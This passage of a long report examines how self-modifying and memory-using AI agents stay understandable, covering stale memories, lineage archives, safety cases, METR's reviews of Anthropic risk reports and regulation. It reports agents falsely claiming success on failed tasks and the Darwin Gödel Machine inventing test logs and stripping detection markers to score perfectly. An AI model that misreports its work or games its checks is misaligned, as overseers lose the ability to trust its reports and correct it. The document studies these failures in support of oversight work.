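The agents rarely reported that they had failed. With complete documentation, the agent said the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience. With incomplete documentation, it said so in 92% of such runs. Suppose the refund shop's payment company starts reading amounts in cents instead of dollars. A saved skill that sends "60" for a $60 refund would now refund 60 cents. The company would confirm a payment and the agent would tell the customer that $60 was on its way, so anyone skimming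 the log would think the refund had succeeded.

Xu and colleagues also tested tasks that the agent could not complete without remembering an earlier task. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when it was in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when it was in a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved skill. Success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task in the conversation to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

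### Remedies that failed, and one that worked

Telling the agent that something had changed, through a version number and an update notice, raised success only from 46% to 50% when the documentation was complete. An instruction in the system prompt to check the documentation lowered success to 29%, because the agents followed it in the earlier task and then ignored it in the later one. Placing the same instruction next to the user's request raised success to 99%. With incomplete documentation, success was only 25%, because the documentation did not contain the answer.

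When Xu and colleagues told the agents to read back what the service had stored after each change and correct any mismatch, success rose to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. The agents made 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, more than twice the 2.9 and 3.1 made by agents with valid experience.

A service can make checking easier by returning the stored record after every change. With this feature, agents needed 4.6 calls per task and succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 45% without it. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the service returned a plainly wrong record and the agent did nothing about it.

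The agents in the read-back test usually still made the old mistake before correcting it. This is fine for a calendar entry, but a refund may already have left the account by the time the agent corrects the mistake. The shop would do better with a payment tool that shows the amount and recipient before the agent confirms.

A team that tests an agent's memory with tidy, invented examples could easily miss the problem. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a read-back step, 84% of agents copied that step and the success rate was 88%, compared with 46% when the earlier work was the agents' own. The result also suggests building a read-back step into every skill the agent saves, although Xu and colleagues didn't test that directly.

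The services were small and changed one detail at a time. All six models ran in the same simple control loop, so a product with its own checking steps might do better. Unlike most of the other tests, those with incomplete documentation were not preregistered.

### Memories that record what they depend on

A memory is easier to check if it includes the facts it came from. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) give the example of an assistant that pays a friend back for dinner. The first time, it looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account and saves that account. Later, the number passes to someone else. If the assistant relies on the saved account, it skips the lookup and pays the wrong person.

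Their alternative stores a certificate with each note, C = {(f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ)}. Each f is a query that only reads data, such as "which account belongs to this number?", and each v is the answer it returned when the agent wrote the note. Before the agent uses the note, ordinary software runs the queries again. If every answer matches, the agent may use the note. Otherwise it solves the task from scratch. The software also checks that the note follows from the stored answers, which can reveal a corrupted note without rerunning any queries.

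Ren and Zhang compared three kinds of agent on 700 tasks. Each agent attempted a task six times, and in one version of the test, the relevant data changed silently after the third attempt. These are the success rates for the last three attempts:

| Agent | Nothing changed | After a silent change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary memory | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| Memory with certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% |

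Ordinary memory helped the agent until the data changed, after which it was far worse than having no memory. With ordinary memory, the success rate was 65 percentage points lower after a change than without one. With certificates, the difference was 10 points. In tasks that required an action, such as a payment, the agent with ordinary memory acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts, and the agent with certificates did so once. Changes in real data would rarely do this much harm, because the test deliberately changed the fact each task depended on.

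When an answer depends on many facts, checking them all can take as much work as solving the task again. Checking only the top few items in a ranking can miss one that rises from much lower. For the 700 tasks, Ren and Zhang had written the kinds of check by hand. On 87 others, a language model wrote the checks, and the success rate after a change was 55.9%, barely above the 55.2% for an agent with no memory. The main benefit there was a 23.1% lower cost.

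For the refund shop, a certificate would link the note about the $150 approval to the approval itself. The software might find that the supervisor had approved $150 for only one order, or had since withdrawn the approval. A developer could use the same record to see why the agent believed it could offer more, and what would make that belief outdated. But the method only works for facts that software can look up. If the agent had written that a customer "seems honest", the software would have nothing to check, and the shop might prefer not to let the agent save such notes.

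### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its family tree

Some agents also rewrite their own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple programming agent and repeats four steps:

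1. Software picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. Software tests the child and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on the programming benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the scaffold, including better tools for editing files and a step that generated several solutions and ranked them.

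Because the archive keeps each agent and its parent, people can trace how the best one developed. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the best agent's ancestors included some versions that scored worse than their parents but contributed something their descendants needed. People could not have learned this from the winning code alone.

The developers also found cheating. In some cases, the agent wrote a false log of running and passing tests. The log then entered its context, so it later treated the tests as real. The developers asked the system to fix this and scored its solutions with a function that detected invented tool use by looking for special markers. Many of the solutions helped, but some removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and one of these got a perfect score. The developers say they caught this quickly because they could trace every change.

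This is good evidence that a lineage can reveal a change that a score doesn't show. It's weaker evidence that people will usually notice such changes, since the account comes from the developers, who describe this case as easy to detect. A subtler edit, spread over several generations, might have looked harmless at each step. The archive also can't preserve the rented models its agents ran on.

The case also suggests which parts agents should not be able to edit. The agents could not change the software that chose parents and maintained the archive, but they could remove the markers, and some did. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents also let the agent edit the procedure for making changes, which leaves fewer fixed parts for people to rely on.

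Later systems also use the lineage to guide the search. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent learn from one in a different family line that attempted the same task. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes HGM, which judges an agent's potential by its descendants' results. Unlike these systems, a customer-service agent can work without a record of its lineage, so its developers have to decide to keep one.

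### Treating every lasting change as a patch

*Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling each lasting change an agent makes to itself as a versioned patch, much like an edit to ordinary software. The patch records where the change came from, what it applies to and how to undo it. Before the change goes live, the changed agent runs in a shadow system on cases it hasn't learned from.

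Suppose the refund agent proposes a skill that skips the request for a photograph when a customer reports a torn seam. The patch would list the conversations that led to the skill, limit it to clothing under $100, and give the steps for removing it. In the shadow system, the agent with this skill would handle copies of real requests without paying anyone, and a person could compare its decisions with those of the current agent.

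Changes to the agent's own success criteria or permissions need approval from someone independent, because an agent can always appear to improve by lowering the standard. The refund agent could raise its pass rate by deleting the test for split refunds. Ren and colleagues warn that an agent that both proposes and accepts its own updates falls into a self-confirming loop. They would allow only changes that make the evaluator stricter, such as added tests, and have people audit those changes. They also recommend treating a self-improving agent as untrusted code, however well its model behaved at first.

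Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, apply a similar idea to a customer-service agent that has learned to offer refunds and goodwill gestures outside company policy. When it meets a case that no rule covers, it asks a supervisor for temporary permission and explains why. If such cases keep going well, it can gain permanent authority over them. This is an illustration, not a trial. The result would depend heavily on what counts as going well. If the company judged by customer satisfaction, the agent would probably gain permanent authority to be more generous.

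### Logs and rollback

A record of self-modification is of little use if the agent can edit it. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) calls for an append-only log, where entries can be added but not removed. It would cover every change the system makes to its own training code, every intermediate version of the model and every dataset it creates for itself. Cryptographic signatures would reveal later tampering, but they can't show that an entry was true when it was written. The false test log in the Darwin Gödel Machine could have carried a valid signature. Software outside the agent's control should therefore write the entries, based on the tool calls that actually ran.

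Hatta also wants these guarantees to survive self-modification, so that when an agent rewrites its training code, people can still verify the new code. Hatta calls this an open research problem and doubts that any current design achieves it. Even making a model repeat its output exactly slows it down. In work that Hatta cites, engineers got a small model to produce identical output 1,000 times, but it processed 61.5% less text in the same time. A later version reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

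For rollback, Biswas and colleagues suggest saving regular snapshots of everything an agent has learned, since the original prompt describes only its starting point. The shop could store a memory snapshot with each release manifest and restore both together. But restoring Monday's snapshot on Friday would also delete four days of useful notes, such as a customer's new delivery preference. If the agent recorded, with each note, the instructions in force at the time and any earlier notes it used, the shop could remove only the notes written under a bad change or based on such notes. Tallam's experiment did not test this kind of tracking, but it suggests why the effort might be worthwhile.

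Reviewing patches one by one can also miss what Tallam argues is the most likely failure, in which many reasonable updates gradually add up to behaviour that nobody approved. To notice this, the shop would need to run a fixed set of cases regularly and compare the results with an early baseline. Those runs have to load the agent's current memory, because release tests that start with empty memory would keep passing while the live agent drifted.

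### How much learning to give up

Forbidding the agent from learning would be the simplest way to keep it understandable, but it would also make the agent less successful at its tasks. When nothing had changed, ordinary memory raised success in Ren and Zhang's tasks from 72.4% to 83.4%, and an agent with certificates kept most of that gain. In Xu and colleagues' tests with incomplete documentation, agents scored 63% without valid experience and 100% with it. An organization with poorly documented tools would therefore lose a lot of performance by wiping its agent's memory every night.

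Strict approval can also block useful changes. If the Darwin Gödel Machine had accepted only versions that beat their parents, it would have lost some of the ancestors of its best agent. A variant of the system that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent did worse in experiments. These results support letting agents try odd changes in a closed test environment and applying strict checks only to versions that will deal with real customers.

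Tallam recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes. This is demanding but possible for weights, because training happens in distinct steps. Ren and colleagues would keep new behaviour in the scaffold until it has proved stable, and repeat safety tests after any change to the weights. Memory is harder to review, because a busy agent might save hundreds of notes a day and no supervisor would read them all.

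The shop can avoid much of that reading by limiting what a note can do. If the control loop adds up all payments on an order and stops any that would take the total above $100, as an earlier section proposed, no memory can raise the limit. The agent could then learn freely which questions help a customer describe a damaged coat, and the note about the $150 approval could at worst make it request a payment that the loop refuses.

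## Keeping the safety argument valid from version to version

The claim that no saved note can raise the refund limit depends on every payment going through the control loop. If a developer later connects a gift-card tool that bypasses the loop, the claim becomes false, and the agent could give a customer more than $100 without causing an error. A shop that has written down this condition with the claim has a reason to check that the condition still holds before the new tool goes live.

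*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy and transport, where safety had meant following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that these rules didn't push developers to examine the dangers of their own systems. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

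### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a test report or a log. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim.

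For example, the refund shop might claim that its agent almost never reports a payment that the payment system hasn't confirmed. The evidence is 300 test runs without a false report. The argument is that these runs put the failure rate below about 1%, and that the test requests resemble real ones. If real customers write very different messages, the test report is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim.

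Developers usually divide a broad safety claim into narrower ones, which may have their own subclaims. A change to the system can therefore weaken the argument in several places, by making evidence outdated, making a claim false, or adding a danger that the argument doesn't cover.

### Adding memory to the refund agent

Suppose the shop wrote its safety case for a version of the agent that forgot everything between conversations. The control loop already refused any payment that would take the total for an order above $100 without an employee's approval. The main claim was that the agent could safely handle refund requests from logged-in customers without an employee watching. It rested on five narrower claims:

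| Claim | Support before the change | After the agent gains memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No order receives more than $100 without an employee's approval | Tests of the loop's code, which handles every payment | Stands |
| 2. The agent almost never reports an unconfirmed payment | 300 clean runs | Needs new evidence |
| 3. If the agent can't establish what the shop has already paid on an order, it hands the case over | 300 clean runs with a failing lookup | Needs new evidence |
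| 4. Nothing a customer writes affects a later conversation | The loop starts every conversation with an empty context | Falls |
| 5. The agent never sees another customer's data | Its only source of customer data, the order lookup, returns only the logged-in customer's orders | Falls |

Claim 1 still holds because the loop reads past payments from the payment records and approvals from the employees' own system. If the loop had relied on the model's output to establish that a supervisor had approved a payment, a note about an old approval could now lead to an overpayment, and claim 1 would be false too.

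Claims 2 and 3 may still be true, but the agent had no notes in its context during the test runs. Claim 3 looks more doubtful because Xu and colleagues found that agents with earlier experience rarely checked whether anything had changed. An agent that remembers paying $60 on an order may therefore not treat a failed lookup as missing evidence.

Claim 4 is false by design, since memory is meant to let one conversation affect another. The shop could replace it with a narrower claim, that a note affects only conversations with the customer it concerns, and support this with tests of the code that retrieves notes. Tests can't determine whether customers should be able to influence their own later treatment, so someone also has to decide that.

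Claim 5 might still be true, but the argument for it no longer holds because the order lookup is no longer the only source of customer data. Tests of note retrieval would repair part of the argument. The agent could still save one customer's address in another customer's note, so the shop also needs a claim about what the agent saves.

If the shop had replaced the model instead of adding memory, claims 1, 4 and 5 would still hold because they depend on ordinary code. Replacing the model would therefore have weakened this safety case less than adding a notes file did, although many people would expect a new model to be the bigger change.

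### Computing which claims a change affects

The shop can trace a change through five claims by hand. For larger cases, *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal method that labels each part of the argument "reuse" if it still holds, "revise" if it doesn't, and "recheck" if the software can't determine which.

The method passes through the argument twice. Working down from the main claim, the software updates each claim to refer to the new system and checks whether each step of reasoning is still sound. It then works up from the evidence. A claim gets the worst label among its step of reasoning and the claims beneath it:

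v(claim) = min{v(step), v(subclaim 1), …, v(subclaim n)}, where revise < recheck < reuse

With the new memory, the software labels the main claim about the refund agent "revise" because claims 4 and 5 have that label. This means the argument no longer shows that the agent is safe, though it may still be. With a new model instead, the main claim would be labelled "recheck". If the software can't judge a step of reasoning, it labels everything beneath that step "recheck", so that people look at the reasoning before spending time on the evidence.

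Murphy and colleagues tried this on part of a safety case for a family of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. One argument covered all 20 permitted combinations of the pumps' optional features. Its main claim was that a pump stops giving the drug as soon as an alarm goes off. The researchers then added a feature that lets users program the infusion, and a history screen for pumps with a display.

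The software showed that the safety argument for existing pumps without a display was still fully supported. For those with a display, it identified the proof that needed rechecking. Programmable pumps had a new type of alarm that the argument didn't cover, so that part of the argument needed revision. A manufacturer could have released the update for the first group of pumps while still working on the others. The same approach would suit an agent that runs in many configurations, as Claude Code does.

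Murphy and colleagues wrote this partial case to demonstrate the method, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a manufacturer's full safety case. They also had a precise model of the pump, which software could search for every alarm. Nobody has a comparable model of how a language model processes a prompt. For the refund agent, the method could probably give definite labels to claims about the control loop, but it would label most claims about the model's choices "recheck" after any prompt edit, which is correct but not very informative. Moving a rule from the prompt into code therefore also makes its safety argument easier to maintain.

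### Safety cases that change with the system

A dynamic safety case is one that developers update as new evidence arrives from the running system. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which developers attach monitors to the assumptions behind each claim. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, or if confidence in a claim drops below a set level, the software reopens the claim. After an update, the software classifies claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. Developers then decide which claims to re-establish first, based on how much each matters for safety and how expensive its evidence is.

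Only the design stage of this cycle exists so far. The researchers built a tool that reruns a mathematical analysis and rewrites the matching argument whenever a developer saves a changed specification. They demonstrated it on an invented scenario in which a robot patrols a nuclear store and slows down or stops as radiation rises. People still add the labels for monitoring by hand. The researchers leave the monitors and the sorting of claims after an update to future work.

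Abeywickrama and colleagues cite earlier dynamic safety cases for automated driving and for systems that reconfigure themselves. They also cite a survey by Cârlan and colleagues, which found that people still maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with many errors. Existing methods for tracing a change also tend to overestimate how much of the case it affects.

Lee and colleagues propose a reusable "continuous-evolution pattern" for AI systems that keep changing. Its main claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. Developers support this claim by showing that the update went through a controlled process with a way to roll it back, that the new version is no worse than the old one in safety tests, and that live measurements stay within preset limits. Every piece of evidence has a date and a link to the version it came from.

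When comparing versions, Lee and colleagues ask for "no statistically significant degradation", but a developer can meet that standard more easily by running fewer tests. The update described earlier that broke 16 of 200 cases and fixed 10 others would pass, even though its results are consistent with anything from a 2-point improvement to an 8-point decline.

Lee and colleagues use a stricter standard that requires the developer to show, with a stated confidence, that any decline is smaller than a chosen margin. With a margin of 2 points, this update would fail. Running too few tests would also count against the developer. Even this standard could let the agent get slightly worse with every release, so the shop should also compare each version with a fixed early one.

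The paper's only case study uses the other pattern, so the continuous-evolution pattern remains a proposal. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a live safety case could overwhelm people with evidence and that the tools to maintain one at scale don't exist yet.

The US Defense Department has a simpler approach. Under *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a system can be approved only after its developers have planned how they will maintain its safety argument. Once the system is in use, it stays approved only if they carry out that plan. They must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever they find an unexpected risk. Each programme defines for itself what triggers a reassessment, and Kapusta and colleagues report no trial of the framework.

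### Accountable partial understanding

A safety case can't wait until someone fully understands the system. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the view that people have never fully understood large software and never will. Attackers take advantage of the gaps, and agents widen them by changing software faster than people can review it. Dykstra therefore asks whether people know where their understanding ends and who answers for it. Partial understanding is accountable if it meets six conditions, shown here with the refund agent:

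1. Each claim has a stated scope and explicit assumptions. The tests of payment reports might cover only requests in English.
2. People can inspect the evidence independently of the agent or tool that made the claim. The agent's own summary of its test results isn't enough.
3. A particular person or role is responsible for each claim.
4. The record shows what remains unknown, such as how the agent behaves when a customer opens two chats about one order.
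5. The people who receive the information can act on it. An employee who sees only a short summary and an "approve" button can't judge a refund properly.
6. Someone keeps the claims up to date as the system changes.

Dykstra regards safety cases as one of the most important ways to meet these conditions. But traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence and changes that people manage. An agent can violate all three assumptions, especially if it writes both the code and the tests meant to check that code.

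To keep the case valid, developers attach each assumption to the claim that needs it. They also keep a register of unknowns. Each entry can have an expiry date, since a gap that is acceptable in an emergency may not be acceptable for a year. Dykstra also recommends reducing an agent's authority as the evidence gets weaker. For example, if claim 3 needs new evidence, the shop could lower the agent's limit from $100 to $20 until it has the new test results.

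Dykstra hasn't measured whether this framework makes systems safer. The framework also leaves largely unspecified how software should detect that an assumption has failed and work out which claims depend on it.

### How long a failed assumption goes unnoticed

One part of the framework, invalidation latency, would be fairly easy to measure. It is the time between an assumption failing and someone marking the argument as unsupported. During that time, people rely on a conclusion that no longer has support.

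The Claude Code fault that kept deleting the agent's reasoning gives a rough example. It lasted from 26 March to 10 April, so the latency was at most 15 days.

If a change goes through the shop's own release process, the latency can be zero. Software can compare the new release manifest with the assumptions in the safety case and mark the affected claims before the release. For a silent change, the latency depends on testing. Suppose the shop tests every T days and each test has a probability d of detecting the failure. If the failure is equally likely at any time between tests and the results are independent, the average latency is

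T/2 + T(1 − d)/d = T(1/d − 1/2)

The first term is the average wait for the next test, and the second is the delay from tests that miss the failure. A weekly test with an 80% chance of detecting the failure gives an average latency of just over five days. Running 200 cases per version gives roughly that chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%. If the rate falls only to 87%, the chance is about 15% and the average latency is about six weeks. An agent that handles 200 requests a day would deal with more than 8,000 customers in that time.

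Dykstra suggests that auditors measure the latency directly by breaking assumptions on purpose. They might alter a prompt, change a tool's permissions or cut off part of the logs, then see whether anyone marks the right claims. In a test copy, the shop could connect a dummy payment tool that bypasses the control loop and time how long someone takes to question claim 1. Such tests show only how the shop handles failures its auditors thought of.

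### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several arguments of this kind about its own models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own harmful actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that argument covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and future models within a stated scope.

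A later argument, about the danger that AI could automate research and development, had a clearer limit. It covered only Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable" model, so a more capable model needs a new argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that, even for the models covered, the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

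Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar limit for frontier models. In their sketch, the safety argument allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolds, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the system reaches that limit, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

Capability is harder to compare than such rules imply. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered the period up to 15 July, when the company's most capable model was one it used only internally. The report described this model as slightly more capable than Claude Mythos 5 overall, but weaker in some areas. It isn't obvious whether an argument that covers Mythos 5 "or a less capable" model would also cover this one.

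In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it said the evidence could still support the lower rating. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well.

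This matters for later versions because companies intend new models to be more capable. A safety case can lose one line of support and still hold if the others are strong enough. Buhl and colleagues expect developers of more dangerous systems to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the system wouldn't use its capabilities to cause it. METR found this kind of support weak, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. So if limited capability no longer keeps the danger low, the conclusion will lose its main support, even if the safeguards are as good as before.

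METR's judgement also appeared 97 days after the end of the period covered by the report, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. The conclusion may well have held for that model too, but someone would have had to show that it did.

### When the law reopens an assessment

Repeating a full assessment after every prompt edit would be impractical, so lawmakers have to decide which changes matter.

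The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get some changes authorised in advance. Normally, a manufacturer has to apply to the agency again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the plan for an infusion pump might include retraining its software on new patient data. Adding programmable infusions would need a separate decision if the plan didn't mention them.

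The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Its broader guidance on managing such devices throughout their life is still a draft, as Mirto and colleagues point out.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A customer who substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider set out in advance are not substantial modifications. The Act doesn't specify whether an agent's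 saving of notes counts as learning.

The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but not refunding coats, so these rules would apply to a lender's agent but probably not to the shop's. They were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the language models inside most agents. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how much understanding is lost. Duan's small fine-tuning adapters used a tiny fraction of the original computing power and still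 spoiled many probes. Adding a prompt or tool requires no training, so it doesn't reach the threshold either.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is big enough to require a report. This lets the definition keep up with the technology, but it also lets developers set the threshold for their own reports.

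The California duty applies to models, so it probably would not have covered the three Claude Code changes, which did not alter the weights. Comparable laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A yearly audit can detect changes that nobody thought were substantial, though possibly many months after they were made.

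Under both the FDA's plans and the European exception, a developer benefits from deciding in advance which changes it expects and how it will check them. The shop could write such a plan even if the law doesn't require one. The plan might let a developer release a reworded greeting after a short test, but require a review of the whole safety case before the agent gets a new way to pay customers.

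### Paperwork that hides doubt

Some safety engineers object that a safety case can create false assurance. Its author wants to reach a particular conclusion, and a long, orderly document can look convincing even when the evidence is weak. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners consider them effective, but they may be poor judges, since they rarely see what would have happened without a safety case.

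The case study by Lee and colleagues, an Australian research group, shows how this can happen. It examines a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people scoring bids for government contracts. The main claim was that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. Two human reviewers had disagreed 3.0% of the time, and a human and the AI disagreed 2.8% of the time. On 200 invented bids, that difference is less than half a bid. The disagreement rate also doesn't measure fairness, because two reviewers can agree on an unfair score. Lee and colleagues say they measured fairness as well but give no figures for it, and they conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

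The tool that Abeywickrama and colleagues built keeps a safety argument consistent with the latest results, so it always looks current. But the argument covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, and a reader might take its recent date as a sign that a person had reconsidered the whole case. Lee and colleagues expect language models to help draft safety cases, though people will still need to review the drafts for accuracy. Dykstra warns that an employee who approves an agent's work without the time or information to question it becomes a "liability sink", who takes the blame without having any real control.

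METR's reviews offer some evidence on the other side. Because Anthropic had written out its reasoning, METR could say which conclusions it accepted and which steps it found weak. An unwritten belief that the models were safe would have been much harder to challenge. METR's criticism also had an effect. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) later published an updated review of the section on automated research because it expected Anthropic to revise the text.

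Those reviews depended on access that most readers don't have. In October, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader who saw only the published argument would have been too confident in it.

The shop can test whether its safety case affects what the agent does by checking what happens when a claim loses support. If someone marks claim 3 as unsupported and the agent keeps paying refunds as before, the mark has had no effect. Automatically lowering the agent's refund limit in response protects customers and the shop, but it also sends more work to employees and gives managers a reason not to mark claims as unsupported. The person who can mark a claim as unsupported should therefore not also have to meet the target for automated refunds.

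## Whether developers still understand what they maintain

People can mark a claim as unsupported only if they know the system well enough to notice that something is wrong. They still need that knowledge when they have manifests, contracts and test results, because someone has to interpret them.

Peter Naur argued in the 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that documents can't fully convey what programmers know about their program. Naur called this knowledge the program's "theory". It lets programmers explain how each part relates to the task in the outside world, say why they built it that way, and see how to fit in a new demand. In one of Naur's examples, a second group of programmers wanted to extend a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. The original group gave them annotated code, extensive documentation and personal advice. In several important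 cases the second group still proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the design, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Years later, after other people had extended the compiler without the original group's help, the accumulated additions had made its original structure ineffective.

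Naur concluded that nobody can fully revive a program from its documents once its team has gone. He based this strong conclusion on a few cases, but the newcomers in those cases already had the relevant information and didn't see when it mattered. Design rationale records can fail in the same way, because a developer has to suspect that one applies before looking for it.

According to InfoQ's *Comprehension as an Architectural Characteristic*, the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls a team's loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt" and the absence of recorded reasons "intent debt". Other writers use "comprehension debt" to mean much the same as cognitive debt. Programmers used to build their understanding of code by writing it, but AI now writes much of it. The article describes an experienced engineer who, during a client demonstration, needed considerable time to work out code that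 she had shipped a week earlier and that had passed every quality check.

### The Copilot rewrite

GitHub's Copilot agent runs on a scaffold, the software that manages its sessions, tools and calls to the model. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how agents helped rewrite this scaffold in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led most of it with support from a team. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the model use at about $120,000 and Toub's time at three weeks. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

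Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines. The average pull request would have contained over 6,000 lines. Even at 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, reading everything would have taken 2,000 hours, or three or four people working full-time for the whole project.

The team may still have its theory of the program. The developers moved one component at a time and kept releasing the product, so much of what they knew about the old design probably still applies. They are less likely to know the details of the new code, and would find out how much that matters when they had to make a change nobody had planned for in the old design.

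### Agentic entropy

*Agentic entropy* is the gradual divergence between what coding agents do and the architecture people intended. The term comes from *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), which argues that reviewers miss this divergence when they follow the usual practice of reading a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds and removes.

In the paper's example, a web application requires all database access to go through one module. A user asks an agent to make the product catalogue faster by caching recent results. The agent adds the cache but fills it by querying the database directly, bypassing the module. The catalogue gets faster, the tests pass, and a reviewer sees only a few lines that look reasonable.

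Suppose a developer later changes the module to hide recalled products. The developer believes this covers the whole application, but the catalogue still shows them. The agent's earlier change had made false an explanation that the reviewer probably wasn't thinking about. After twenty such changes, each acceptable by itself, nobody could rely on the rule.

*Beyond the 'Diff'* describes two other ways this can happen. An agent may tidy up old code that looks redundant, such as a delay that prevents a rare clash between two processes. Reviewers may also face so much generated code that they approve it without really checking it. As they understand less of the system, they notice fewer violations, and their understanding declines further.

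The proposed remedy has three parts:

1. Developers write the system's architectural rules in a form that software can read.
2. Software records the agent's tool calls and stated reasoning as it works.
3. The software turns this record into a graph of steps and flags any step that conflicts with a rule.

Reviewers should be able to reconstruct the main steps in the graph themselves. If they can't, that is a sign of cognitive debt under the framework.

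So far the only demonstration is the invented catalogue example, and the paper calls for empirical studies. The example is also a weak case for recording the agent's reasoning, because the direct query appears in the diff and a simple automated check could reject any database query from outside the module. InfoQ recommends such checks for architectural boundaries. Recorded reasoning would be more useful for a departure that no written rule covers, but the software flags only conflicts with written rules, and a model's stated reasons can leave out the real one. Writing the rules down still seems worthwhile, but it is still unclear whether the graph helps reviewers understand more or just gives them more to read.

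### What practitioners report

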